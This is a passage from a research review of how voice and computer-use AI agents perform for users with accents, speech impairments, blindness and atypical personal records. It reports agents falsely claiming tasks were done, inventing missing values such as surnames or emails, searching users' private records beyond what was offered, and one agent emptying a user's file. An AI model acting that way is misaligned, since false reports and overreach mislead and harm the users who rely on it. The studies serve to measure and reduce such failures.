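The differences between providers suggest that much of the loss is avoidable. All three agents were tested on the same voices, so if these had been too hard to understand, Google's agent should have done worse with them too. Its score probably had room to fall, even though it failed more than half the tasks, because it dropped 11 points when callers interrupted and made other natural interjections. Still, the result doesn't show that an agent can be both as consistent across voices as Google's and as successful as OpenAI's. Callers with the five other voices fared better with OpenAI's agent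 (60%) than standard callers did with Google's (45%).

The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain. xAI's score rose four points with interruptions added, probably by chance, and xAI lost more points from accents alone than from accents, noise and interruptions combined. OpenAI's 11-point loss could therefore be several points too high or too low.

The voices also differed in behaviour as well as accent, which Bogavelli and colleagues criticise. The instructions for the Bangladeshi voice specified slow, distracted speech that seemed to come from far away, and those for the Senegalese voice specified a hurried, slightly annoyed caller. All the voices were synthetic and all the calls were in English, and Ray and colleagues call their accent findings indicative rather than definitive. The models date from December 2025 and February 2026, and all three providers have since released newer ones.

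### Later tests in English

Bogavelli and colleagues kept the caller's behaviour the same and switched to a synthetic voice with a French accent. The cascades' task completion rate fell by 10 percentage points on average, and by 17 points for the worst one. None of the three speech-to-speech agents became significantly less accurate. This suggests that the separate transcription step is a weak point, but removing it doesn't guarantee equal service. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5, which was in both studies, lost 11 points with the five voices in τ-Voice but showed no significant loss with the French-accented one. The studies used different accents and tasks, and chance may also have contributed to the difference in results. The French-accented voice was also a different voice from the standard one, so this test doesn't completely isolate the effect of accent.

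*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested newer models on a much narrower job. In most of the 200 tasks, the agent calls a customer to collect one missing value, such as a name or an email address. A text agent got all 200 right. In spoken calls, the gap between the best-served and worst-served of the same five voices was 28 points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, 27 for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 and 15 for xAI's Grok.

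Some gap between the best and worst of five voices is expected by chance. If each voice made about 40 of the 200 calls, that gap would typically be about 18 points even if all five voices were equally clear. Among the individual systems, only Gemini's results gave statistical evidence of a difference between voices. But when the researchers combined the systems, the older American voice did significantly better than the Indian, Senegalese and Bangladeshi voices, so the differences are probably not all chance. Ray and Barres warn against treating these simulated results as evidence of differences between groups of people.

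More worryingly, the agents asked for spelling and read values back more often when a value was difficult or unfamiliar, but no more often for the voice they served worst. A caller whom the agent often mishears therefore gets no extra checks when giving an ordinary name.

#### Real recordings

*Talk2Agent* (Chiba, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used human speech. A group of 98 people recorded instructions for 351 tasks on a desktop computer, with five recordings of each task. An agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 61.8% of the tasks from written instructions and between 55.4% and 59.3% from the recordings, depending on how the system processed the speech. This loss of 2.5 to 6.4 percentage points is smaller than in the phone tests, but the tasks were different, and the people read from scripts that stated file names and other details explicitly.

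The study doesn't break down success by accent or group. Results were similar across the five sets of recordings, but this is weak evidence of fairness because each set mixes many speakers. A person whom the agent consistently misunderstood would barely affect the average.

The newest benchmarks that check whether a voice agent reached the right final result all use simulated users, according to *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field. Real callers may be less patient about repeating themselves, or may give up.

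#### Acoustic stress

Ivry and colleagues propose a paired test that could help to separate poor audio from other causes of failure. The agent attempts the same task from an original recording and from a damaged copy, for example with the word "fifteen" replaced by silence. The tester counts completed tasks, wrong actions and the extra turns the caller needed. An agent that guesses "fifteen" correctly without asking still fails, because its next guess could be wrong. Their example figures are hypothetical, and they report no results by accent. Running the test with real speakers of different accents would show which callers need extra turns, as well as whose tasks fail.

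### Six Indian languages

*VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tested spoken requests in English and six Indian languages. Its main score is the share of requests for which the system filled in the details of the tool call correctly, whether or not it finished the task. The best system, which combined OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper with the language model Llama 3.3 70B, scored 60.6% in English and 39.2% across the Indian languages. Part of this gap may reflect different content, because the English set includes requests that the Indian-language sets lack.

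Scores varied widely between the languages in that average. On requests that needed one tool call, this system scored 76.9% in Hindi, above its 72.0% in English. It scored 58.5% in Telugu, 55.8% in Marathi, 52.9% in Tamil, 43.2% in Bengali and 35.1% in Malayalam.

Much of the loss came from transcription. In the five languages other than Hindi, a system using the language model Gemma 3 27B scored 41.2% on the single-call requests with Whisper's transcripts and 79.6% with perfect transcripts. Replacing Whisper with a recogniser made for Indian languages, while keeping the same language model, raised the score to 63.2%, recovering more than half of the loss. The systems are now old, and Jain and colleagues left out commercial voice assistants because of cost. They also used synthetic speech, although they varied the voices by imitating recordings of different speakers.

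### Slurred speech, stuttering, deafness and age

The evidence on speech impairments is limited to transcription, so it shows which speakers a recogniser mishears but not how many of their tasks an agent would complete.

Dysarthria is slurred or unclear speech caused by a condition that affects control of the speech muscles, such as cerebral palsy or Parkinson's disease. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on recordings of eight people with dysarthria. For mild dysarthria, the leading services had word error rates of about 1% to 2%, close to those for typical speech. For severe dysarthria, every service had a word error rate above 51%. The mild group had only two speakers and the severe group four, and the models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are out of date.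 Still, the choice of speakers alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The share of tasks that fail could be higher or lower than the word error rate of over 51%. An agent can miss several words of "could you please cancel my order" and still do the right thing, but one wrong letter in a surname may be enough to block the call. Failures may also matter more to these speakers, because many people with motor impairments find voice the easiest way to use a computer, or the only one.

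*Cripping AI* (2026), which draws on work with a nonprofit organisation of people who stutter, describes speech systems that are optimised for fluency and speed and often handle stuttering badly. Timing may be as big a problem as transcription. If an agent treats a silent block in the middle of a name as the end of the caller's turn, it may search for only half the name, much as the agent in the Patel call cut in after one letter.

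The closest test of stuttering in a voice agent is a condition in τ-Elicitation where the caller falters while spelling and starts again. This had no detectable effect on success, but the restarts were scripted and spoken by a fluent synthetic voice, so they are a weak substitute for a stutter.

The only older caller in τ-Voice and τ-Elicitation is the synthetic voice of the woman in her early 80s. GPT-Realtime-2 and Grok both performed best with her voice, but a real person of that age may also have trouble hearing the agent or following a fast exchange. None of the agent tests described here reports results for deaf speakers.

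### Spelling, read-back and adapted recognition

The simplest fix is to have the agent check what it heard. Ray and Barres compared agents that decided when to check with agents that followed a fixed procedure of spelling or reading back the value, correcting it and getting confirmation. The procedure raised success by 15 to 37 points and added 21 to 28 seconds to each call. It helped with both easy and hard values, so developers probably shouldn't reserve it for unusual names.

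When agents chose their own way to check a value, they often failed to correct errors. Of 347 values that agents first heard wrongly, 10% ended up correct with no repair step, 24% with spelling alone, 26% with read-back alone and 35% with both. Agents often repeated the original mistake or invented a new value. These figures don't prove that using both steps works better, because the agents chose when to use them. Ray and Barres report the gaps between voices only for these self-directed calls, so it is unclear whether the fixed procedure also makes service more equal.

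The agent can also check each value against the records as soon as the caller gives it, and ask again if it doesn't match. In tasks with several values, this raised the success rate from 64% to 82%. It would suit a delivery address better than a bank's identity check, where asking again for one detail would show an impostor which one was wrong.

Software can also try to correct the transcript afterwards. Chiba and colleagues had a language model repair technical terms using information from the user's computer, such as file names. This added less than one point to success on the desktop tasks. On 15 command-line tasks chosen because they had the most relevant files, it raised one recogniser's results from 40.6% to 52.5%, but across a wider set of 50 tasks it made almost no difference.

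For people with speech impairments, researchers have mostly tried to improve recognition itself:

- **Adapting to the individual.** Alsayegh and Masood cite earlier work in which adapting a recogniser to a speaker cut word errors by about 37%. This needs recordings of that person, which a shop doesn't have when a customer first calls.
- **Training on dysarthric speech.** In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026), training a model with added context recovered 17% to 20% of the mispronounced words that a version using sound alone had missed.
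- **Using a language model to fill in unclear words.** *Bridging ASR and LLMs for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) found that recognisers with this feature held up better as dysarthria became more severe. Alsayegh and Masood found no such advantage among commercial services for severe dysarthria.
- **Making stuttered speech fluent.** *STEAMROLLER* (2026) describes a system built to do this. It reduced word errors by 7% to 11% for moderate or severe stuttering and by 3% for mild stuttering.

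All four results are for transcription, and none measures how many more tasks an agent would complete. Spelling and read-back have task-completion results, but only with a cooperative synthetic caller who spells accurately and hears every letter. Someone with severe dysarthria may find spelling an email address exhausting, and the agent may mishear the letters too. Reading the address back won't help a caller who can't hear it.

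## Disabled users and agents that operate a computer

A computer-use agent operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. It could help disabled people a great deal, because someone who can't find or press a button can ask the agent to do it. But it could also make mistakes that they would have trouble noticing. Most of the evidence concerns blind and low-vision people.

### How a screen reader user and an agent work a computer

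A screen reader is software that reads the contents of the screen aloud or sends them to a braille display. The user moves through a program with the keyboard, often one item at a time, and hears the name of each button or field. Shortcuts make this faster, but the user has to remember them, and the screen reader may not announce changes elsewhere on the screen.

Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, had eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people do the same 60 everyday tasks on a Windows laptop, without an agent. The blind and low-vision group pressed an average of 179 keys per task, mostly to move around, while the sighted group needed 73 mouse and keyboard actions. The blind and low-vision group also took longer (211 seconds per task, compared with 92) and completed fewer of the tasks (about 85%, compared with 99%). They often repeated an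 action to confirm that it had worked, which sighted participants could check by looking.

Like a sighted person, a computer-use agent works from the image on the screen. It takes a screenshot, and a model chooses one action, such as clicking at a certain point. Software carries out the action, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the task as done. Some agents also read the accessibility tree, a structured list of buttons, fields and labels that programs provide for screen readers. A sighted user can watch the pointer move and the menus open, but a blind user may hear little or nothing of this.

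People can mean three different things when they say that such agents work badly for disabled users:

- Agents fail more often when the user is disabled. Testing this requires a comparison of failure rates between disabled and non-disabled users of the same agent.
- Agents fail more often when they have to work through assistive technology, such as a magnified screen. This is about the agent's working conditions, and a researcher can test it without any disabled users.
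- Disabled users find the agent's errors harder to see. This could be true even if the failure rate were the same for everyone.

### Three weeks of blind users' commands

The largest study of blind people using a computer-use agent is *Are We There Yet?*, by Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026). Eight blind people installed an agent called OLLA on their own Windows computers and used it for three weeks. The researchers encouraged them to give it at least ten commands a day. The participants gave it 1,258 commands in 12 programs, most often Word and Excel. OLLA ran on GPT-5 during the study, and the researchers later ran the same commands with four other models.

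| Model | Completed | Partly completed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% | 34.3% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% | 34.1% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 43.9% | 34.9% | 21.2% |
| UI-TARS | 39.8% | 34.2% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 37.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% |

In the tasks it partly completed, GPT-5 got through an average of 68% of the necessary steps before going wrong. Partial progress doesn't always help the user much. For example, when asked to save a file as a PDF, the agent opened the export menu and chose the right format but never pressed "Save".

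Four people examined the records of each run and labelled what went wrong. The table shows the most common problems in the 597 commands that GPT-5 did not complete. A run can have more than one problem.

| Problem | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on a control that isn't there | 24.6% | Looking for password protection under the wrong tab |
| Missing an option hidden behind a menu | 21.4% | Failing to open the window for custom margins |
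| Following a familiar procedure that doesn't fit | 17.1% | Using Word's steps in OneNote |
| Choosing a common default | 11.4% | Picking "Narrow" margins instead of the requested size |
| Losing track of what came before | 10.2% | Being unable to return to the previous sheet |
| Failing to coordinate two programs | 7.4% | Copying a chart from Excel but not pasting it into Word |

In 20.6% of the partly completed tasks, GPT-5 dropped or changed something the user had specified. For example, it changed a font to Arial but left out the requested size. In another 17.6%, it stopped too early or didn't stop when it should have, as when it kept adding new sheets to a workbook.

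Several of these errors show up mainly in how a document looks. One agent inserted a flat pie chart instead of a 3D one, and another put a page number on the right instead of in the centre. In another case, the agent wrongly told the user that Word had no option for the margins they wanted. A blind user who had never found the option would have more reason to believe the agent than a sighted user, who might spot it in the menu.

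The study had no sighted comparison group, so it can't show whether agents fail more often for blind users. Sighted people giving the same commands would probably have run into most of the same problems, because the agent can't see a hidden menu no matter who gives the command. Agents could still fail more often for blind users if, for example, those users delegate harder tasks or leave details out of their commands because they don't know which options a program offers.

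These results are not directly comparable with those of Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, whose agent completed 78.3% of its tasks using an older version of Claude Sonnet. Those researchers wrote the tasks themselves, with full instructions and a clearly defined result, and included websites as well as desktop programs. The different tasks could explain the entire 30-point gap. Newer models have also replaced GPT-5, so the success rates are probably too low for the best current agents.

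### Tasks that users kept to themselves

Some participants told Kodandaram and colleagues that they had kept sensitive tasks, such as those involving banking, passwords or personal documents, away from the agent. Others gave up on a type of task after repeated failures. For instance, some avoided advanced formatting in OneNote after the agent struggled with similar editing in Word.

The 52.5% success rate therefore covers only the tasks that people were willing to hand over. It would probably have been lower if they had kept delegating the kinds of task that failed. The effect of leaving out banking is less clear, because paying a bill may be easier for an agent than formatting a document, even though a mistake with a bill costs more.

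In the formula for expected harm, this caution lowers both the number of tasks delegated and the average loss from an uncaught error. The recorded harm could be small because users have protected themselves, but they lose the agent's help, which can be substantial. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with four blind or low-vision people, who took 42 seconds per task with an agent and 217 seconds with a screen reader alone. Someone who does all their banking by screen reader because the agent is unreliable loses time, even if they never lose money to an agent's error.

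The diary study can't show whether blind people are more reluctant than sighted people to give an agent access to their bank accounts. Its participants did not want to rule out consequential tasks altogether, but they wanted the agent to explain its plan and ask before doing anything hard to undo, such as deleting a file.

### Agents limited to a keyboard or a magnified screen

After recording people at work, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues gave the same 60 tasks to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested it under three conditions and allowed it twice as many steps in the two restricted ones.

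| Condition | Success | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, keyboard and full screen | 78.3% | 5.4 minutes |
| Keyboard only | 41.7% | 10.8 minutes |
| Screen magnified to 150% | 28.3% | 17.9 minutes |

An agent running on the open model Qwen3-VL completed 20% of the tasks under normal conditions and none under the other two.

These figures show that agents do much worse when they have to work through assistive technology. No disabled person gave the agent a command in these tests, so the figures aren't evidence that agents fail more often for disabled users. A blind person can normally let the agent use the mouse and see the whole screen. The relevant success rate would then be 78.3%, the same as for a sighted person giving the same instructions.

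The keyboard-only test is also a poor imitation of using a screen reader, because the agent could still see the screen and couldn't use the screen reader's speech, which blind people rely on. An agent that could use the speech and the accessibility tree might do better.

The restrictions matter more when a person and an agent share the work. A screen reader user who takes over halfway through a task needs to know which item is selected, and an agent that moves around by keyboard may be easier to follow. Magnification could also cause failures directly if an agent on a low-vision person's computer received screenshots of only the magnified area, as in the last row of the table. The developer could avoid this by giving the agent an unmagnified image.

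With its normal controls, the agent's success rate was about 21 percentage points below that of sighted people, but only about 6 points below that of blind and low-vision people. The agent can therefore be a reasonable substitute for a blind or low-vision person's own work even when it is a poor one for a sighted person's. When asked to record part of the screen, all eight sighted people succeeded by dragging the mouse, while all eight blind and low-vision people failed because they needed unfamiliar keyboard shortcuts. However, the agent took 325 seconds per task, longer than either group.

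### Errors that are hard to see

The best evidence that blind users miss agents' errors comes from a one-week field study by Peng and colleagues. Four blind or low-vision people used a browser agent for everyday tasks such as shopping and scheduling. The agent reported completing 484 tasks, but the researchers judged that it had done only 189 correctly.

The other 295 varied in severity. In 113, the agent clearly failed, for example by adding an item to the cart as the cheapest without sorting the results by price. In 107, the user left out something important, such as the date of a flight, and the agent left the field empty or kept the default. In the remaining 75, several options fitted the request and the agent picked one without asking. If someone asks for the cheapest sparkling water and three flavours cost the same, choosing one at random is inconsiderate but arguably does what they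 asked. If only the clear failures are counted, 23% of the agent's reports of success were false, compared with 61% on the researchers' broader count.

Follow-up interviews showed that, in 95% of the cases where the agent acted without clarifying what participants wanted, the participants had not realised they had a choice. The agent kept a written log of its actions, but the log rarely showed accurately whether those actions had worked.

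Peng and colleagues did not give the same tasks to sighted people, who might have missed some of these errors too, since people who can watch an agent don't always do so. The software developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little real-time monitoring of their coding agents, although they checked the work in other ways.

The difference may therefore lie more in the time and effort needed to check afterwards. A sighted shopper can glance at the cart, while a blind shopper has to move through the page item by item. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), blind people who followed AI instructions described carrying out each step, waiting for the screen reader and sometimes undoing the step to be sure. Checks that take a sighted person seconds could take them minutes. People probably skip more checks when each one takes longer, but none of these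 studies measured what share of errors blind and sighted users catch.

### Help from an imperfect assistant

An assistant that makes mistakes can still be a large improvement for people whose existing tools work badly for them. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Struggle to Success*, tested AskEase, which gives screen reader users instructions to carry out themselves. It takes a screenshot, records the selected item and the screen reader's recent speech, and looks up the program's documentation. It then gives numbered keyboard steps.

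Twelve blind people attempted unfamiliar tasks in Word or Excel. Each had 20 minutes to do two tasks with AskEase and 20 minutes to do another two with their usual tools, mostly chatbots and search engines. They completed an average of 1.5 tasks with AskEase and 0.5 with their usual tools. Everyone finished at least one task with AskEase, but eight finished none with their usual tools. Participants complained that the usual tools gave long answers and instructions for mouse users.

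AskEase was far from reliable. In a separate test of 45 tasks, its first answer was enough to complete only 18, though the number rose to 43 after up to three requests for further help. AskEase also invented menu items, suggested a shortcut that another program was already using, and gave one participant an Excel formula that referred to the wrong cell.

The user's involvement probably explains why these mistakes did limited damage. When someone presses a shortcut and nothing happens, they know at once that the advice was wrong. A wrong formula is more dangerous because it still produces an answer, though the participant noticed that the age it gave was wrong.

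One participant, a programmer, used a coding agent as his usual tool. It completed both Excel tasks in under eight minutes, whereas he finished only one in 20 minutes with AskEase. But the agent emptied his Excel file, and he had to duplicate the file by hand before he could continue. A less experienced user might not have known how to recover.

The study is small, and the researchers chose tasks that participants didn't know how to do. It shows that AskEase helped blind users, but without a sighted group, it can't show whether AskEase narrowed the gap between blind and sighted users.

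### Letting a blind user follow and stop an agent

OLLA covers the basics of non-visual supervision. Users can open it from any program with a keyboard shortcut and review its steps with a screen reader. It gives audio feedback after every action and when it judges the task complete. These features make the agent's activity easier to follow, but they can't by themselves reveal an error that the agent hasn't detected. For example, if the agent overlooks the font size, it may still announce that it has finished.

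The user also needs to be able to check the result. OpenAI's Operator, a 2025 agent that Peng and colleagues tested, worked in a browser on a remote computer and showed the user a stream of images. Participants found it easy to instruct but hard to check, because their screen readers couldn't access the page. An agent that works in the user's own browser avoids this problem.

Peng and colleagues built an agent, Morae, that pauses when the user has a choice to make. If someone asks for the fastest flight without giving a date, Morae lists the missing details in a form that a screen reader can navigate. It plays different sounds for clicking, typing, asking a question and completing an action. The user can also ask a second AI model to check the result. Ten blind or low-vision people tried nine tasks with Morae and two other agents.

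| Agent | Tasks completed (of nine) | Average time | Awareness of results (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morae | 5.5 | 129 seconds | 6.4 |
| Operator | 3.9 | 87 seconds | 4.6 |
| TaxyAI | 2.6 | 56 seconds | 2.6 |

The awareness scores measure how well informed participants felt, not how many errors they caught. A reassuring sound could raise the scores even when the agent was wrong. The completion figures are better evidence that the pauses helped, although participants spent more time on each task.

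Agents have difficulty pausing at the right moment. In a test on 256 tasks, Morae succeeded in 65.6% of those that required a pause, compared with 50.8% for Operator. In tasks that didn't require one, Morae did worse, at 44.8% compared with 55.5%. About 40% of its pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong point, and it missed about 30% of the pauses it should have made. Users who face many needless questions may start approving everything without listening. One participant was happy to let the agent work alone and suggested letting each user choose how often it pauses.

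The case for a pause is stronger for an action such as a payment. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) introduces a test called NeXUI, in which the agent must explain each step in language suited to non-visual use and must not say that something has changed before the change appears on the page. In 43 of the 225 tasks, the agent must also stop and ask for approval. In one of these, it fills in a payment to a contact but must not press the final button.

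The best model Patapati tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash, passed 44% of a sample of 25 tasks. This probably understates what agents can do, because Patapati tested only Google's smaller, cheaper models and gave them no screenshots. The test also fails agents that complete a task by a valid route other than the expected one. NeXUI's scoring is more useful than its results so far, because it lets developers check whether an agent keeps its user informed as well as whether it finishes the task.

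### Motor, cognitive and hearing disabilities

Tests of working computer-use agents with people who have motor, cognitive or hearing disabilities are hard to find. *AccessEval*, by Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025), covers all three groups, but it tests written answers instead of actions. It asked 21 language models 234 general questions, along with versions of each that mentioned one of nine types of disability. The answers to the disability versions tended to be more negative and contain more factual errors, particularly for hearing, speech and mobility. However, a question about educating a child with a disability can be harder than one about educating any child, which may explain some of the difference.

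For people with motor disabilities, the main problem may be stopping the agent in time. Many can see an error as easily as anyone else, but some control the computer through a single switch and need several seconds to select a button. In the normal condition of Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues' study, the agent acted about every three seconds, so it could easily act again before such a user stopped it. An agent that waits for approval before important actions would suit these users better than one that relies on a stop button.

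Deaf people can use a text-based agent without hearing anything if it also shows audio alerts on the screen. The closest study, *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), compared ways of controlling a voice assistant, including a touch interface. Its participants all used American Sign Language daily. Written English is a second language for some signers, so agents might misunderstand their requests, as they sometimes do with other learners of English, but this is untested.

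Research on cognitive disabilities has mostly looked at attitudes toward agents or at other kinds of AI. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang and colleagues (2025) showed older adults storyboards of imagined agents. People in the early stages of cognitive decline wanted agents that would make them less of a burden on their caregivers, while healthy participants worried that relying on one might increase their risk of dementia. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026) covers 45 people with cognitive impairment, 14 of them through their caregivers, but they used health tools such as medical chatbots and memory training.

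Approval requests may protect this group less well. Someone who has forgotten what they asked for can't easily judge whether the agent is about to do the right thing, so the agent may need to restate the task in simple words each time it asks for approval. Asking a caregiver instead could catch more errors, but it would also give the caregiver a say in the person's private affairs.

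## Names, records and lives that systems do not expect

An agent can understand every word of a request and still fail because the user's details don't fit the software it has to use. This can happen with:

- a person who has a single name, or two surnames
- an address such as "the blue house behind the petrol station"
- earnings that change from week to week
- a thin credit file, which covers too few loans or too short a period to reveal much
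- a child living with his aunt, when the form offers only "parent" and "legal guardian"

Such data is atypical only relative to what a system expects. W3C, the body that sets web standards, notes that Spanish speakers commonly have two family names and that many people in southern India, Malaysia and Indonesia have only a given name. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) estimates that about 7 million US adults are "credit invisible", meaning they have no credit record, and another 25 million have thin credit files, together about 12% of adults. These counts depend heavily on method, and the CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, has roughly halved its earlier estimate of the credit invisible.

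### Too few examples, or no valid entry

An agent can mishandle unusual details because its model has seen too few examples of them. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that language models learn rare facts less reliably than common ones. A fact that seldom appears in the training text causes few adjustments to the model, and later text can overwrite them. When asked about such a fact, the model often produces a fluent false statement instead of expressing doubt. For example, models that do well on standard bar exam questions often invent answers about local statutes and the procedures of lower courts. An agent applying for a little-known local benefit could make mistakes for the same reason.

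Larger models retain more of this rare knowledge, and an agent can look up a rule that its model lacks. Neither helps when a form doesn't accept the true answer. If a website requires a family name, there is no correct entry for an Indonesian user who doesn't have one.

Models do seem to account for single names. *XYBench* (2026) tests how models respond to questions that rest on a misconception. In one example, which asks for code to split full names into two parts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out that "Madonna" would leave the surname empty. Gemini 3.1 Pro warned that software can't tell a middle name from part of a longer surname, and recommended a form with two separate fields. That would solve the splitting problem, but if both fields were compulsory, people with a single name would have nothing to enter in one of them.

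### A family name that does not exist

Suppose a woman whose only name is Suharti asks an agent to register her with a clinic. The agent enters "Suharti" under "Given name" and submits the form, but the site rejects it because "Family name" is a required field.

The agent could stop and tell her that the form won't accept her name. She would still be unregistered, but she would know it and could phone the clinic. The agent could also ask her what to enter, since she has probably met this problem before and may know how her name was entered in other records. Leanpub's *Personal names*, from a book about computer errors, describes government systems that enter a single name twice, as in "Neli Neli", and countries that replace the missing name with a marker such as FNU, LNU or XXX. The right choice may differ between offices.

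The agent could instead make up a surname, entering "Suharti Suharti", "Suharti Unknown" or her husband's surname, which it found in an old email. The form goes through, the agent reports that she is registered, and neither she nor the clinic notices a problem. Weeks later, the clinic can't match her to her insurance record, much as a voice agent can't find the account of a caller whose surname it misheard.

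Inventing a value is the most dangerous response because it hides the failure. All three responses might count as failures in the formula for expected harm, but she notices the first two at once, while the invented name will probably go unnoticed until it causes trouble. W3C reports that some people also invent values, typing "." or "Mr." in a compulsory family-name field to get past it, but they know what they typed and can mention it at the front desk.

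An invented value can also lead to a false conclusion. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory agent, running on the open model Qwen3-32B, that was asked about defects at one workstation. It made up an identifier for the station, the database returned no records, and the agent reported that the station had no defects. In 72 tool calls where the software accepted any text, the model made up 43% of the identifiers. Similarly, an agent that searched for a benefit claim under an invented surname could tell Suharti that she had never applied.

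Researchers differ slightly on what counts as invention. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separates actions based on made-up or misread information from other mistakes, such as opening the wrong page because the agent doesn't know the software. In one of its cases, an agent was seeking a colleague's approval to delete some files. She asked it a question it had no information to answer, and it replied "1-2 weeks". The voice-agent test by Bogavelli and colleagues is stricter. It counts any value in a tool call that doesn't come from the user or an earlier result as a fabrication, even if the guess turns out to be right. That includes placeholders such as "UNKNOWN" and extra characters added to make a confirmation code the right length.

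### How often agents invent a missing value

The closest test to Suharti's case is *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gave web agents a summary of a user's details that lacked one item the website required. The agent could still access the user's other records, although the user had not offered them for the task.

In the job application, the missing item was an email address. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each submitted a guessed address in all ten runs and failed the test's check every time. When the summary included the address, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded every time. If the application had been real, an interview invitation might have gone to a stranger instead of the applicant.

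On the other websites, the agents more often searched the user's private records. When a medical form was missing a detail, GPT-5.4 opened 58.3% of the private sources, compared with 16.7% when nothing was missing. Cheong and colleagues suggest that agents tend to guess fields with a predictable format, such as an email address, and search for those without one, such as an insurance number. If so, agents would probably guess a missing surname too.

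Instructions helped only partly. When the researchers told agents which sources they could use and asked them to leave unavailable fields blank, the agents still disclosed something they shouldn't have in 77% of the completed tasks, and the success rate fell to 30%. The test is limited as evidence about atypical users because the applicant did have an email address, so a true answer existed, and because the web pages encouraged the agents to volunteer extra information. The models tested are also no longer the newest.

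#### The format of the answer

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) shows that the form can cause models to invent answers. Usman gave 13 models a social media post with counts of likes and replies but not the text of the replies, and asked how people had reacted. The models answered in prose, in a data form with an "insufficient evidence" option, or in a data form where every field was required. The table shows how often four of the models invented a reaction.

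| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Compulsory fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 wrote in prose that the evidence was missing, yet it filled in the compulsory fields every time. In all 40 trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill them in. The other nine models, all small open models, always invented an answer when the fields were compulsory and usually did so even when they could decline to answer.

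The type of field also mattered. In a second experiment, the models had to describe a customer whose phone call nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 picked a mood for the customer from a fixed list in all 20 trials, but it never made up a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the text box. The three Claude models invented nothing here, so a model that invents in one setting may not do so in another.

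Usman tested models that fill in data fields for other software, and an agent completing a form for a user may behave differently. But menus for marital status or type of household are also fixed lists, and an agent cannot note in them that none of the options is true. A text box allows a note, but Leanpub's book warns of software that reads such a note as a name and produces a person called "No Name Given Sandhya".

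#### Admitting the gap, and asking about it

An invented value does less damage if the agent mentions it. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, in which the user had left things out. Qwen's and Google's models often filled the gaps without asking or stating their assumptions, while GPT and Claude models, apart from the smaller ones, tended to state their assumptions. In the paper's example, someone who relies on public transport books a room based on a travel plan, then discovers that the plan assumes a car.

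Some tests have rewarded agents for making up personal data. An earlier test from Microsoft's researchers marked an agent down for stopping at a page of customer details, even when it could continue only by inventing them. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) changed the scoring so that stopping there counts as a success. They also trained their new agents to fill in what the user has provided and ask for the rest, and they discarded practice runs in which the agent made up details it should have requested. The main tests had no simulated user to answer questions, though, so the scores don't show how well these agents ask for missing details.

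Asking helps only if the agent asks about the right thing. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) gave computer-use agents requests from different kinds of users, such as experts and older people. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question before acting did not improve its completion score on these requests, which went from 0.434 to 0.421. In the main experiment, only 24% of 609 questions concerned something the user had left out. A required field should be an easier case, because the red message shows exactly what is missing.

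None of these tests has the agent do the same task for users with ordinary details and users with atypical ones, so the difference in failure rates between the two groups is unknown. Even a test built around paperwork, such as *FormGym* (2025), can miss the problem, because it gives the agent a description of a person that contains the answers and mainly tests whether the agent can put them in the right places.

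### Robodebt and MiDAS

Governments were automating decisions about people with irregular lives before AI agents existed. Two of these earlier systems, described here, show what can happen when software assumes that everyone's earnings are steady.

Australia's Robodebt scheme aimed to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. It ran from early 2015 to late 2019, according to Services Australia, the government's benefits agency. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry, found that the scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which spread a person's earnings evenly over a longer period.

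Suppose someone earns $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. She claims benefits only in the fortnights without work and reports her earnings correctly.

| | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $500 | $500 |
| Benefits | None | Paid in full |
| How it looks after averaging | Nothing to recover | Overpaid |

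Her earnings for the year are $13,000, which averages to $500 a fortnight, so she appears to have left $500 unreported in every fortnight she didn't work. Suppose that benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 a fortnight (an invented rule). She then appears to have been overpaid $175 in each of those 13 fortnights and to owe $2,275. The average also understates what she earned while working, but this doesn't reduce the debt because she claimed no benefits then. Averaging would give the right answer for someone who earned $500 every fortnight, so the error falls entirely on people with irregular work. A false debt of this size is also much harder on a household without savings.

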